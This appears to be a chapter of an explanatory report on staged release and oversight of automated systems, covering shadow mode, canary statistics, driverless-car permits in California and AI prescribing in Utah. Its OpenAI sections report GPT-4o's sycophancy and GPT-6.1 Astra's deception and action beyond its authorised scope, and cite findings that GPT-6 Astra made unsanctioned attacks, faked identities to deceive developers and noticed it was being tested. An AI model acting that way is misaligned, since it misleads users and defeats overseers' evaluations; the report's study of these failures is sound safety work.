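The shop should write down the conditions for leaving shadow mode before it sees the results. The run has to be long enough to cover changes in the work and to let outcomes arrive. In Zurich, the lack of a recorded reason for an appointment had strongly influenced the model's predictions, but the share of appointments without one fell from about 13–15% in the early training years to 5–6% by the later phone-call study. A one-month test could easily have missed this trend. For the refund desk, the run should probably include January, when people return Christmas presents. Great Ormond Street reported its model's results month by month, which makes a decline easier to spot than a single average does.

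Rare cases may need a separate test. Seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester ran chest X-ray software in shadow mode for two months on 13,802 images. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, explain that two months was too short to find out which patients had cancer. They assumed that 1% did and tested the software's sensitivity on 1,282 older X-rays from patients with confirmed lung cancer.

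With the chosen settings, the software would have prioritised 96% of the known cancers and 22% of the routine X-rays. A broader setting would have raised these to 97% and 38%. Combining live images with known cancers let the hospitals compare safety and workload without waiting years. However, the older set included only cancers where the original radiologist had reported an abnormality, so it doesn't show how the software would handle cancers that radiologists missed. Some of the researchers also work for companies that supply the technology.

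When a team has too few past examples, it can create difficult ones. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for documented stress tests on inputs such as scans distorted by metal implants before a model leaves the silent stage. It also requires checks for bias across patient groups.

Those checks should report how many relevant cases each group contained. In the second Toronto trial, the model's sensitivity was 100% for girls, but only six of the obstructed kidneys belonged to girls. By the calculation used earlier for a clean record, six successes out of six can't rule out a miss rate as high as 39%. Some of the six may also have been repeat scans of the same child, which would weaken the evidence further.

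The gate should cover practical problems as well as accuracy. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, recommends using the silent phase to check whether data arrive on time and how many alerts a model would raise. A refund system that would send clerks more cases than they can check isn't ready, however accurate it is. The review also recommends suspending a live system if necessary inputs are missing or its performance falls outside limits set in advance.

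Finally, a named person should decide whether the system leaves shadow mode. At the refund desk, this could be the head of customer service, who will have to deal with its mistakes, rather than the developer, who may be under pressure to launch. She needs the authority to extend the trial or reject the system. She could also approve only part of it, such as store credit below £50, while bank transfers stay in shadow mode.

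## Canary release, rollback and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

When a new version leaves shadow mode and starts to affect people, a canary release limits how many it affects. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners carried underground to warn them of gas, which overcame the birds first.

### Splitting the traffic

At the refund desk, the software could use a fixed formula to turn each customer's account number into a number from 0 to 99, and give the new version to everyone whose number is 0. About 1% of customers would then always get the new version. Assigning a version to each claim instead would be simpler, but a customer refused by one version could resend the claim and reach the other. The shop would also struggle to trace later complaints to a version, since the same customer might have dealt with both.

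The old version's customers serve as a control group, and the shop should compare the two groups over the same days. If a courier drops a pallet of kettles on Tuesday, both versions will receive more difficult claims. If the shop compared the new version with last month's figures instead, it would wrongly blame the new version.

AWS's *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production* describes how Amazon's cloud service automates the switch. The old version runs on one group of servers and the new version on another, and the operator chooses how traffic moves between them:

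| Method | How traffic moves |
|---|---|
| All at once | Everything moves to the new version, and monitoring starts then. |
| Canary | A small portion moves first. If it does well, the rest follows in one step. |
| Linear | Traffic moves in equal steps, and the operator chooses how many. |

Alarms set by the operator monitor the new servers for a fixed time, which AWS calls the baking period. If an alarm goes off, the service can automatically send traffic back to the old servers. If none does, it completes the switch and shuts down the old servers. A rollback after that is slower because someone has to start the old version again.

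AWS gives slow responses and high error rates as examples of problems a bad update can cause. Software can measure both within minutes, so they suit automatic rollback. But a refund system that paid every claim, valid or not, would still be fast, run without crashing and please customers. To notice the problem, the shop needs a clerk to audit a sample of refunds from each group, which might take days. The shop could let software roll back the new version if more than 2% of claims end in a technical error, and name a person who must stop the canary if the audit finds more mistakes than a set limit allows.

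### How many cases a canary needs

Suppose the old version fails in 0.1% of cases and the team wants to know whether the new version fails twice as often. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two failure rates, the number of cases needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test finds a difference between equally good versions 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time. The table applies the formula to a canary that gets 10,000 cases a day, with a control group of the same size.

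| New version's failure rate | Cases in each group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 1,100 | Under 3 hours |
| 0.2% | About 23,500 | Over 2 days |
| 0.12% | About 431,000 | 43 days |

A canary release therefore reveals a disaster within hours, but it takes days to show that a rare failure has become twice as common. In a one-hour baking period, this canary would process about 417 cases. It would average 0.4 failures at the old rate and 0.8 at the doubled rate, so the most likely result at either rate is no failures.

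The refund shop, with 10,000 claims a month, would need almost five months to reach 23,500 cases even if it sent half of them to the new version. A small organisation can't rely on a canary release to catch rare failures, and has to learn what it can from old cases and shadow mode.

The formula also assumes that cases are independent, which is doubtful when the shop splits traffic by customer. If each customer sends five claims whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 42,000.

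### Repeated looks and slow harms

Few teams will wait two days without checking the results. If the versions are equally good and the team tests for a difference at the 5% level each time it looks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% with five evenly spaced looks and about 25% with twenty. Each look is another opportunity for random variation to produce a significant result. Watching many metrics causes the same problem. With twenty unrelated metrics, at least one will differ significantly by chance 64% of the time.

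A team can correct for this by planning the looks in advance and using a stricter test at each. With five looks, a significance level of about 1.6% at each keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. A team might accept a higher rate, since an unnecessary rollback usually causes only a delay. Widening the release at the first look that shows no significant difference is riskier, because an early look has little statistical power to detect a real difference.

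A short canary can miss harms that take weeks to appear, however many customers it includes. Fraudsters may need weeks to notice that no clerk reads their claims, and a bank may take a month to report a disputed payment. The shop could keep a small random group on the old version for two months after the wider release, to have a fair comparison when slow effects appear.

### What OpenAI changed in GPT-4o

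In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model may exploit the quirks of its human raters to make its answers look better without improving them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

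Willison (2025) criticised OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, as "relatively thin", but compared this second account to a good postmortem of a service outage.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each signal represents something OpenAI wants, such as correctness or safety, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

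The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It believes the thumbs data probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user can worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

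OpenAI's diagnosis is early and cautiously worded, but it explains how a team can test every component and still be surprised by how the product behaves.

### The checks it passed

OpenAI put the combined model through its usual review:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
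| Expert testing | Long conversations between experienced staff and the model | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

An A/B test gives two groups of users different versions and compares the results, so here it served as a canary release. None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. Some expert testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style.

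OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to launch the update when the test results were good but a few people were uneasy about it. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

The decision to launch looks worse in hindsight than it probably did then. Testers may also have felt that something was slightly off about updates that turned out fine, and OpenAI doesn't report how often that happened. If testers doubt half of all updates, blocking each one they doubt would stop many good ones. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch long enough to ask the testers what bothered them and write a test for it.

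### Five days from release to rollback

The second account gives this timeline:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Saturday and Sunday | Monitored early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended |
| Late Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation |
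| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

Users quickly noticed the flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that they complained about it, and OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it monitored over the weekend. By then the update had gone to everyone. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a harmful reply to even one in 100,000 would have affected about 5,000 people.

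The change to the system prompt was a useful first response because OpenAI could make it within hours. It reduced much of the harm but left the same trained model in place. OpenAI says the full rollback took as long as it did because it had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. A plan for a system this large should therefore include a fast partial fix and a slower complete one, with a realistic time estimate for each.

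### A gate detects only what it measures

In OpenAI's A/B test, users liked the new version. A larger test would not have helped, because it would only have made that result more certain. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on thumbs ratings, which were among the results compared in the A/B test. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and the higher ratings then look like an improvement in the test.

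A test for sycophancy could have been small. Suppose a team writes prompts that a good answer would disagree with, such as one from a user who plans to spend all their savings on lottery tickets. If the old model endorses 10% of these plans and the new one 25%, the team would need about 100 prompts for each version, by the formula used above for canaries. They could run the test in an afternoon without involving users, but it would be harder to recognize beforehand that endorsement of bad plans is worth measuring.

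After the rollback, OpenAI promised to:

- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even on the basis of qualitative evidence and even when A/B results look good
- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process, and improve its offline and A/B tests generally
- give more weight to expert testers' impressions
- offer some updates first to volunteers, in an "alpha" phase
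- check more closely whether models follow its Model Spec, the document that describes how they should behave
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback, and to let users choose among several default personalities.

The new sycophancy tests address the failure that had just happened. The promise to let qualitative evidence block a launch could help prevent future failures, because an expert may notice a problem that nobody has written a test for. It will work only if the experts can explain their doubts and someone is willing to delay a popular product because of them. Measuring long-term satisfaction would add evidence that a short A/B test lacks, although a user who comes to depend on flattery might report being satisfied for months.

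### A release stopped at the gate

OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before any customer received it. The company had planned to launch it in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not release it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

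*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Jain compared the model with its predecessor on whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported the actions it had taken. The model did worse on both evaluations. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

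A persistent agent finishes more work, so users might well have given GPT-6.1 Astra higher satisfaction ratings, much as they had a flattering chatbot. In 2025, OpenAI used its tests of deception more to track progress than to block launches. Its decision to shelve Astra fits its promise to change that, though one case can't show how consistently the company applies the new rule.

The public criteria mostly describe what the tests cover. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the previous model, lists tests of whether a model obeys restrictions and warnings, whether it deceives users about code or a broken search tool, and how it behaves in realistic work environments. It also lists a simulation based on OpenAI's internal coding traffic and evaluations by outside groups. To judge how strict the gate was, outsiders would also need GPT-6.1 Astra's scores and the pass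 marks OpenAI had set beforehand.

A model that compares well with its predecessor may still be unsafe, because the predecessor may be unsafe too. If each model only has to match the last one, a poor release lowers the standard for later models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, cites a report from the UK's AI Security Institute on GPT-6 Astra, which customers were already using. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models and sometimes created fake identities to deceive developers. It often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret.

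Jackson supports the decision but objects to OpenAI making it. A company loses customers when it delays a model, and its competitors may be less careful. He wants a regulatory framework that lets governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release, as regulators already do at some stages for driverless cars. The US government had intervened more informally in June 2026, when it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*.

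OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model. On 17 November 2026, it published the safety report for the next version, the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, which has a section on deception.

A gate before public release also does not prevent harm during development, when a company's own staff and agents are already using the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after that report, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* that training takes place without internet access, that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. Replacing a model that hundreds of millions of people use is much harder, and took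 a day in 2025.

### Selected users first

Google gave its Gemini 4 Carbon model to chosen organisations before releasing it to the public. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced it in *Gemini 4 Carbon* on 28 October 2026 as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. A model that helps people find and fix security flaws can also help them find and exploit those flaws. Google therefore started with a group of cyber defenders and planned to add trusted partners gradually, as TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* explains. Google also took part in the US government's voluntary testing of models before release.

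The conditions for early access under Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* are public. The program favours defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies, and Google checks each applicant's security history and ethical record. Partners may use the models for tasks such as analysing malware, but only for defence or academic research. They may give access only to their internal security teams, must track how those employees use it, and may not share or resell it.

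The programme's rules cover who may enter and how partners must behave, but they don't specify a test result that would justify opening a model to everyone else. At the launch, Google promised wider access "as soon as possible" without giving a date. Thirteen days later, on 10 November, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Consumers needed a subscription to a plan that starts at $100 a month in the US, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026).

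Unlike a canary, this kind of release is meant to give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. Thirteen days may be enough to find many flaws but is a short time to fix them in a hospital's old equipment. The release is also a poor way to estimate how the model will behave with the public, because vetted security teams have little reason to misuse it and don't ask it for personal advice. Releasing it to a random 1% of users would show more about ordinary use, but that group would probably include a few attackers.

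### Users who never agreed to go first

A common objection to staged release is that it makes some people test subjects without their consent. Customers in a canary release usually don't know they have a new version, and they encounter its early mistakes while everyone else benefits from what the team learns.

The usual reply is that a full release exposes everyone to the same untested behaviour. Suppose a service has ten million users, and a new version seriously misleads one in 1,000 of the people who use it before the team notices. A 1% canary would harm about 100 people and a full release about 10,000. The people in the canary are no worse off than they would have been under the full release.

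This is a good argument for a canary over an immediate full release, but it doesn't justify starting a canary too early. If the team could have found the fault with 100 written prompts or a week in shadow mode, those 100 people suffered needlessly. In OpenAI's 2025 A/B test, for example, users received a model whose sycophancy a small offline test might have caught.

Asking for volunteers, as OpenAI proposed with its alpha phase, solves the problem of consent but provides weaker evidence. People who sign up for early versions are probably more experienced and more forgiving than the average user, and are unlikely to include people in a crisis. A team could start with volunteers to find obvious faults and then use a random canary to measure the rest, while telling users that it tests new versions this way and letting them opt out. It should also draw a new random group for each release, because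 a fixed formula based on account numbers would select the same 1% of customers to go first every time.

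## Driverless cars in California, from safety driver to remote help

A company that wants to run driverless cars in California needs a state permit for each stage of release, and the state can restrict or withdraw those permits later. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues them under rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. The law firm Sidley points out in *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* that no other state makes a permit depend on a set number of test miles.

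### Who responds when the car reaches its limits

The rules use the levels of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering society, as the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains. For oversight, the most important difference between the levels is who must respond when the system fails or meets conditions it can't handle.

| Level | What the system does | Who responds at its limits |
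|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most gives warnings or momentary help | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver, who watches the road throughout |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, who watches the road throughout |
| 3 | Drives under set conditions | A person in the driver's seat, when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives under set conditions | The system |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | The system |

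The "set conditions" are called the operational design domain, which might be certain city streets in dry weather. At Level 3, the person may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over. This is hard because someone who has been reading for half an hour may need several seconds to understand the traffic. From Level 4 up, nobody in the car has to respond, so the car needs its own fallback.

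That fallback is the minimal risk condition, which California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. It is not always safe, because a car that stops in front of a fire station rather than on the hard shoulder may delay a fire engine. For deployed vehicles, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* therefore asks companies to explain how a failing car will get clear of moving traffic where practicable.

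### Three permits and the miles between them

The table shows the stages for vehicles designed to run with nobody in the driver's seat. Light vehicles weigh up to 10,000 pounds, or about 4.5 tonnes.

| Stage | Driver's seat | Miles required first, light vehicles | Miles required first, heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | A trained driver who can take over at once | None | None |
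| Driverless testing | Empty | 50,000 with a safety driver | 500,000 with a safety driver |
| Deployment | Empty | Another 50,000, driverless | Another 500,000, driverless |

Companies must drive the miles on public roads throughout the intended operational design domain. Truck companies may drive up to 400,000 of each phase's 500,000 miles in other states. During testing, a company may carry members of the public but can't charge them.

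A company with a driverless testing permit must apply again to add a type of road, an area or different hours, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. It also needs another 25,000 test miles for a light vehicle and 250,000 for a heavy one. New software is not on the list of changes that require a new application, although an update can change how a car drives on every road it already uses.

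Each application also needs a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The law firm Covington counts 14 areas that the safety case must address and notes that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk". The DMV may ask outside experts to help it evaluate the safety case.

Companies with testing permits must then report every month on:

- miles driven
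- failures that made a safety driver take over, even if a simulation suggests that no crash would have followed
- driverless cars that got stuck in a traffic lane and needed someone to drive or retrieve them
- hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles an hour.

The record of takeovers matters because a good safety driver prevents crashes. Without it, 50,000 crash-free miles might show only that the driver was alert.

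### What 50,000 miles can prove

If vehicles drive 50,000 miles without a particular kind of event, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the event's rate is no higher than 3 in 50,000 miles, or about one in 17,000 miles. Many Americans drive nearly 17,000 miles in a year. For heavy vehicles, 500,000 miles without such an event give a limit of about one in 167,000 miles.

The required 50,000 miles are far too few to support a claim about deaths. US traffic crashes kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, or one per 92 million. A car 100 times as deadly would still have about a 95% chance of completing 50,000 miles without killing anyone. The rules also set no maximum number of crashes for those miles. The company reports what happened, and the DMV decides whether it is acceptable.

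Kalra and Paddock (2016), researchers at the RAND Corporation, worked out in *Driving to Safety* how many miles a claim about deaths would need. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, it would have to cover

$$\frac{3}{1.09/100{,}000{,}000} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate needs roughly 96 deaths to be that precise. They concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone before release.

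The mileage requirement can still reveal frequent problems. If a car brakes hard once every 1,000 miles, 50,000 miles will produce about 50 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 28%. Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day can meet the requirement in 50 days, so it excludes companies with almost no road experience without delaying others much. It would be more useful if companies had to drive the miles with the version they want to release.

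### What the safety case and crash records add

A safety case can cover events too rare to appear in a short test. Engineers can stage a child running out from behind a van a thousand times in simulation and on a closed track, and explain what the car does if a sensor fails. The weakness is that the company chooses the scenarios. California's rules allow but don't require the company to explain how it tests for unsafe situations it hasn't yet identified, and nobody can check that such a search is complete.

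Crash records from deployed cars provide a different kind of evidence, and there is now much more of it than in 2016. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles by the taxi company Waymo with benchmarks for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse. The researchers worked for Waymo, and such comparisons depend on how well the benchmark matches the roads and corrects for minor crashes that people never report. Even so, a reduction this large in serious crashes is good evidence that the cars were safer than human drivers on those streets.

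The study's 56.7 million miles are too few to compare Waymo's death rate with that of human drivers. At the national average rate, human drivers would have been involved in about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so a record of none would prove little. The study covered surface streets, and Waymo began taking passengers onto California freeways only in late 2025. A strong record on surface streets can't replace testing on freeways, which are a different operational design domain.

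### How Cruise lost its driverless permits

Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, had driven millions of driverless miles when the DMV suspended its permits in October 2023. On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

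The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore tried to get out of traffic to stop more safely when it should have stayed where it was, and this made the woman's injuries worse.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which also investigated for Cruise, concluded that staff had tried to play it all but that a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the dragging clearly. Staff knew about the dragging but didn't point it out to the officials.

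On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, effective immediately. Its main grounds were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the suspension returned it to the first stage. It never regained the other two permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis in December 2024.

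The second ground would have been serious even if the crash had been unavoidable. The DMV relies heavily on companies' own records, so it can't safely let a company run driverless cars if those records may be incomplete. The current rules require a car to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but the crucial evidence in the Cruise case came from the seconds after it. The DMV can demand more data, but it has to know that the data exists.

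### Restrictions short of suspension

Suspending a permit is a drastic response to a problem that occurs only on some roads. The 2026 rules let the DMV instead restrict a company's fleet size, area, road types or hours, or require a person in the car under certain conditions. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also lists limits on speed and weather. The DMV restricted Cruise less formally in August 2023, when it asked the company to halve its fleet and Cruise agreed.

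A company normally gets 15 days' notice of a suspension. Even if nobody has been hurt, the DMV can act at once when it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning that severe injury is substantially likely if it waits for an investigation to finish.

The DMV used this power on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California but let them continue on surface streets. Six days earlier, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and stopped its freeway service in other states as well.

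After similar incidents on 18 May, Waymo had already paused freeway rides in four cities, updated its software to try to fix the problem and resumed in late July, as *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) adds that the DMV had imposed earlier restrictions. To return to freeways this time, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

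Miles would be a poor measure of that because most freeway miles contain no construction. The DMV could instead ask how many closures the cars have encountered. Suppose Waymo tests 300 varied closures without an error, which rules out failure rates above about 1%. If its fleet then encountered 100 closures a day, a 1% failure rate would still put an average of one car a day among construction workers. The DMV could see that remaining risk from a count of closures, but might miss it in a record of a million clean freeway miles.

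### Remote assistance as escalation

A driverless car can also pass a difficult decision to a person in an office. California's rules distinguish a remote driver, who steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the car information, advice or a new goal while the car keeps driving itself. For example, an assistant might look at a camera image and confirm that a lane is closed, and the car would work out how to go around it.

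Remote help of this kind is escalation that the system initiates. If the car stops until somebody confirms its plan, it is also prior approval of a single manoeuvre, even though the car drives most of the route alone.

Remote assistants need a driving licence and must be trained and certified for each type of request they handle. They must be able to stop the car where it is. Remote drivers also need a permit from the DMV. The company must describe how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants should be available. Its safety case must cover response times and connection delays.

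The rules for assistants set no minimum number of staff per car and no limit on how long a car can wait for help. The 30-second limit applies when police, firefighters or other emergency officials contact the company. A company could meet that limit by reserving a few staff for officials while hundreds of cars waited for help.

### The San Francisco power cut

A power cut on 20 December 2025 affected 130,000 customers in San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

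Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some of the delays added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and returned them to depots in groups.

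Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. Each car was following a cautious rule that had worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo acknowledged that the confirmation checks, introduced early in its deployment, needed to change to suit its current scale.

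IMDA's advice that AI agents should refuse an action when no supervisor answers doesn't work well for driverless cars, because a car waiting at a junction blocks the street, while a refund can wait in a queue without hurting anyone else. Stanford CIS points out that some of the stopped cars were blocking other Waymo cars, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. Assistants who handle each car separately could easily miss this.

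### When every car asks at once

Waymo has not published how many requests arrived, how many people answered them or how long the cars waited, but a simple example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request. Together they clear 40 a minute. If 60 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. In general, with $\lambda$ requests a minute, $n$ assistants and $s$ minutes per request, the backlog after $t$ minutes is

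$$B = \left(\lambda - \frac{n}{s}\right)t.$$

After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait 15 minutes. If the lights then come back on and requests fall to 30 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 10 a minute and takes another hour to clear.

The same 20 people would seem more than enough on a normal day. If 1,000 cars each ask for help once every 100 minutes, 10 requests arrive per minute and the staff are busy a quarter of the time. They can therefore handle 40 requests per minute, and the chance of getting more than that in a given minute is practically zero as long as the cars ask independently. In a power cut, the requests are no longer independent because every car meets the same problem. If each car then asks about once every 17 minutes, 60 requests arrive per minute. A company that plans its review capacity from average demand will miss this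 risk.

It could respond in several ways:

- **Add staff.** Thirty assistants could clear 60 requests a minute, but they would have no slack, and on a normal day they would be idle five-sixths of the time. Staff on call would cost less, if they could start within minutes.
- **Answer faster.** At 20 seconds per request, the original 20 people could keep up, but they would have a third less time to notice a cyclist in the junction.
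- **Answer once for many cars.** One person could confirm that the power is out across a district, instead of hundreds of cars asking about each signal.
- **Run fewer cars.** The company could stop accepting rides as soon as the queue passes a set length, before the streets fill with waiting cars.

Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests. It began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This resembles answering once for many cars, but it also raises the cars' autonomy level in unusual conditions. Whether that is safe depends on how often assistants had refused a car's plan, which Waymo hasn't published. If they approved nearly every crossing, the checks mostly caused delay. If they stopped one dangerous crossing in 500, removing the checks could allow about 14 dangerous crossings on a day with 7,000 dark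 signals.

California's new rules partly address such emergencies. Local officials can tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes. That helps only if the cars can receive the order and move. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the December power cut also disrupted mobile networks. A car without a connection can't ask for help. The rules require companies to have a backup network and to describe what their cars will do if the connection fails.

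Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should respond to a badly handled blackout by demanding proof that the company can handle an earthquake. The safety case must describe how a company rehearses its response to incidents, but the rules don't specify a test with hundreds of simultaneous requests. The DMV could ask for such a test without putting a car on the road. The company would send its assistants recorded requests from the December power cut at the original rate, disconnect some of the simulated cars, and measure how long the others waited and how many wrong answers they received.

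## Utah's trials of AI prescribing

In two of Utah's trials of AI prescribing, the extent of human review depends largely on how many patients a system has handled, much as California's driverless permits depend partly on miles driven. Doctronic's system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written, and Nolla Health's system writes new ones for acne. In both trials, physicians first check every prescription before the patient gets it, then check every one afterwards, and finally check only a sample. Nolla's is one of several health care trials that Utah launched in October 2026. Others cover prescription renewals and postpartum physical therapy (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

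State law normally lets only licensed people make prescribing decisions. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the Office can adjust a rule for one AI product for a limited, supervised period, but only with the agency that regulates the field. Federal law doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

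Doctronic's terms are in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the title calls it a draft, all parties had signed it by 24 October 2025. The state's licensing division agreed not to take enforcement action over renewals that follow the plan. Patients can still sue, and the Office can end the agreement at any time for any reason. The service opened in January 2026.

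### What Doctronic's system may renew

The plan is in Schedule B of the agreement, which Doctronic wrote. A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system looks up the latest prescription through Surescripts, an American prescription network. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a physician.
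3. The system asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

The system is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The agreement lets it renew 192 drugs. Many are fairly harmless, such as vitamin D and hay fever tablets, but others include antidepressants, diabetes drugs and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The risk of a renewal depends on the drug. Doctronic describes routine renewal as a lower-risk encounter, which is true of vitamin D, but a patient who has developed a bleeding ulcer could die if the system renews a blood thinner.

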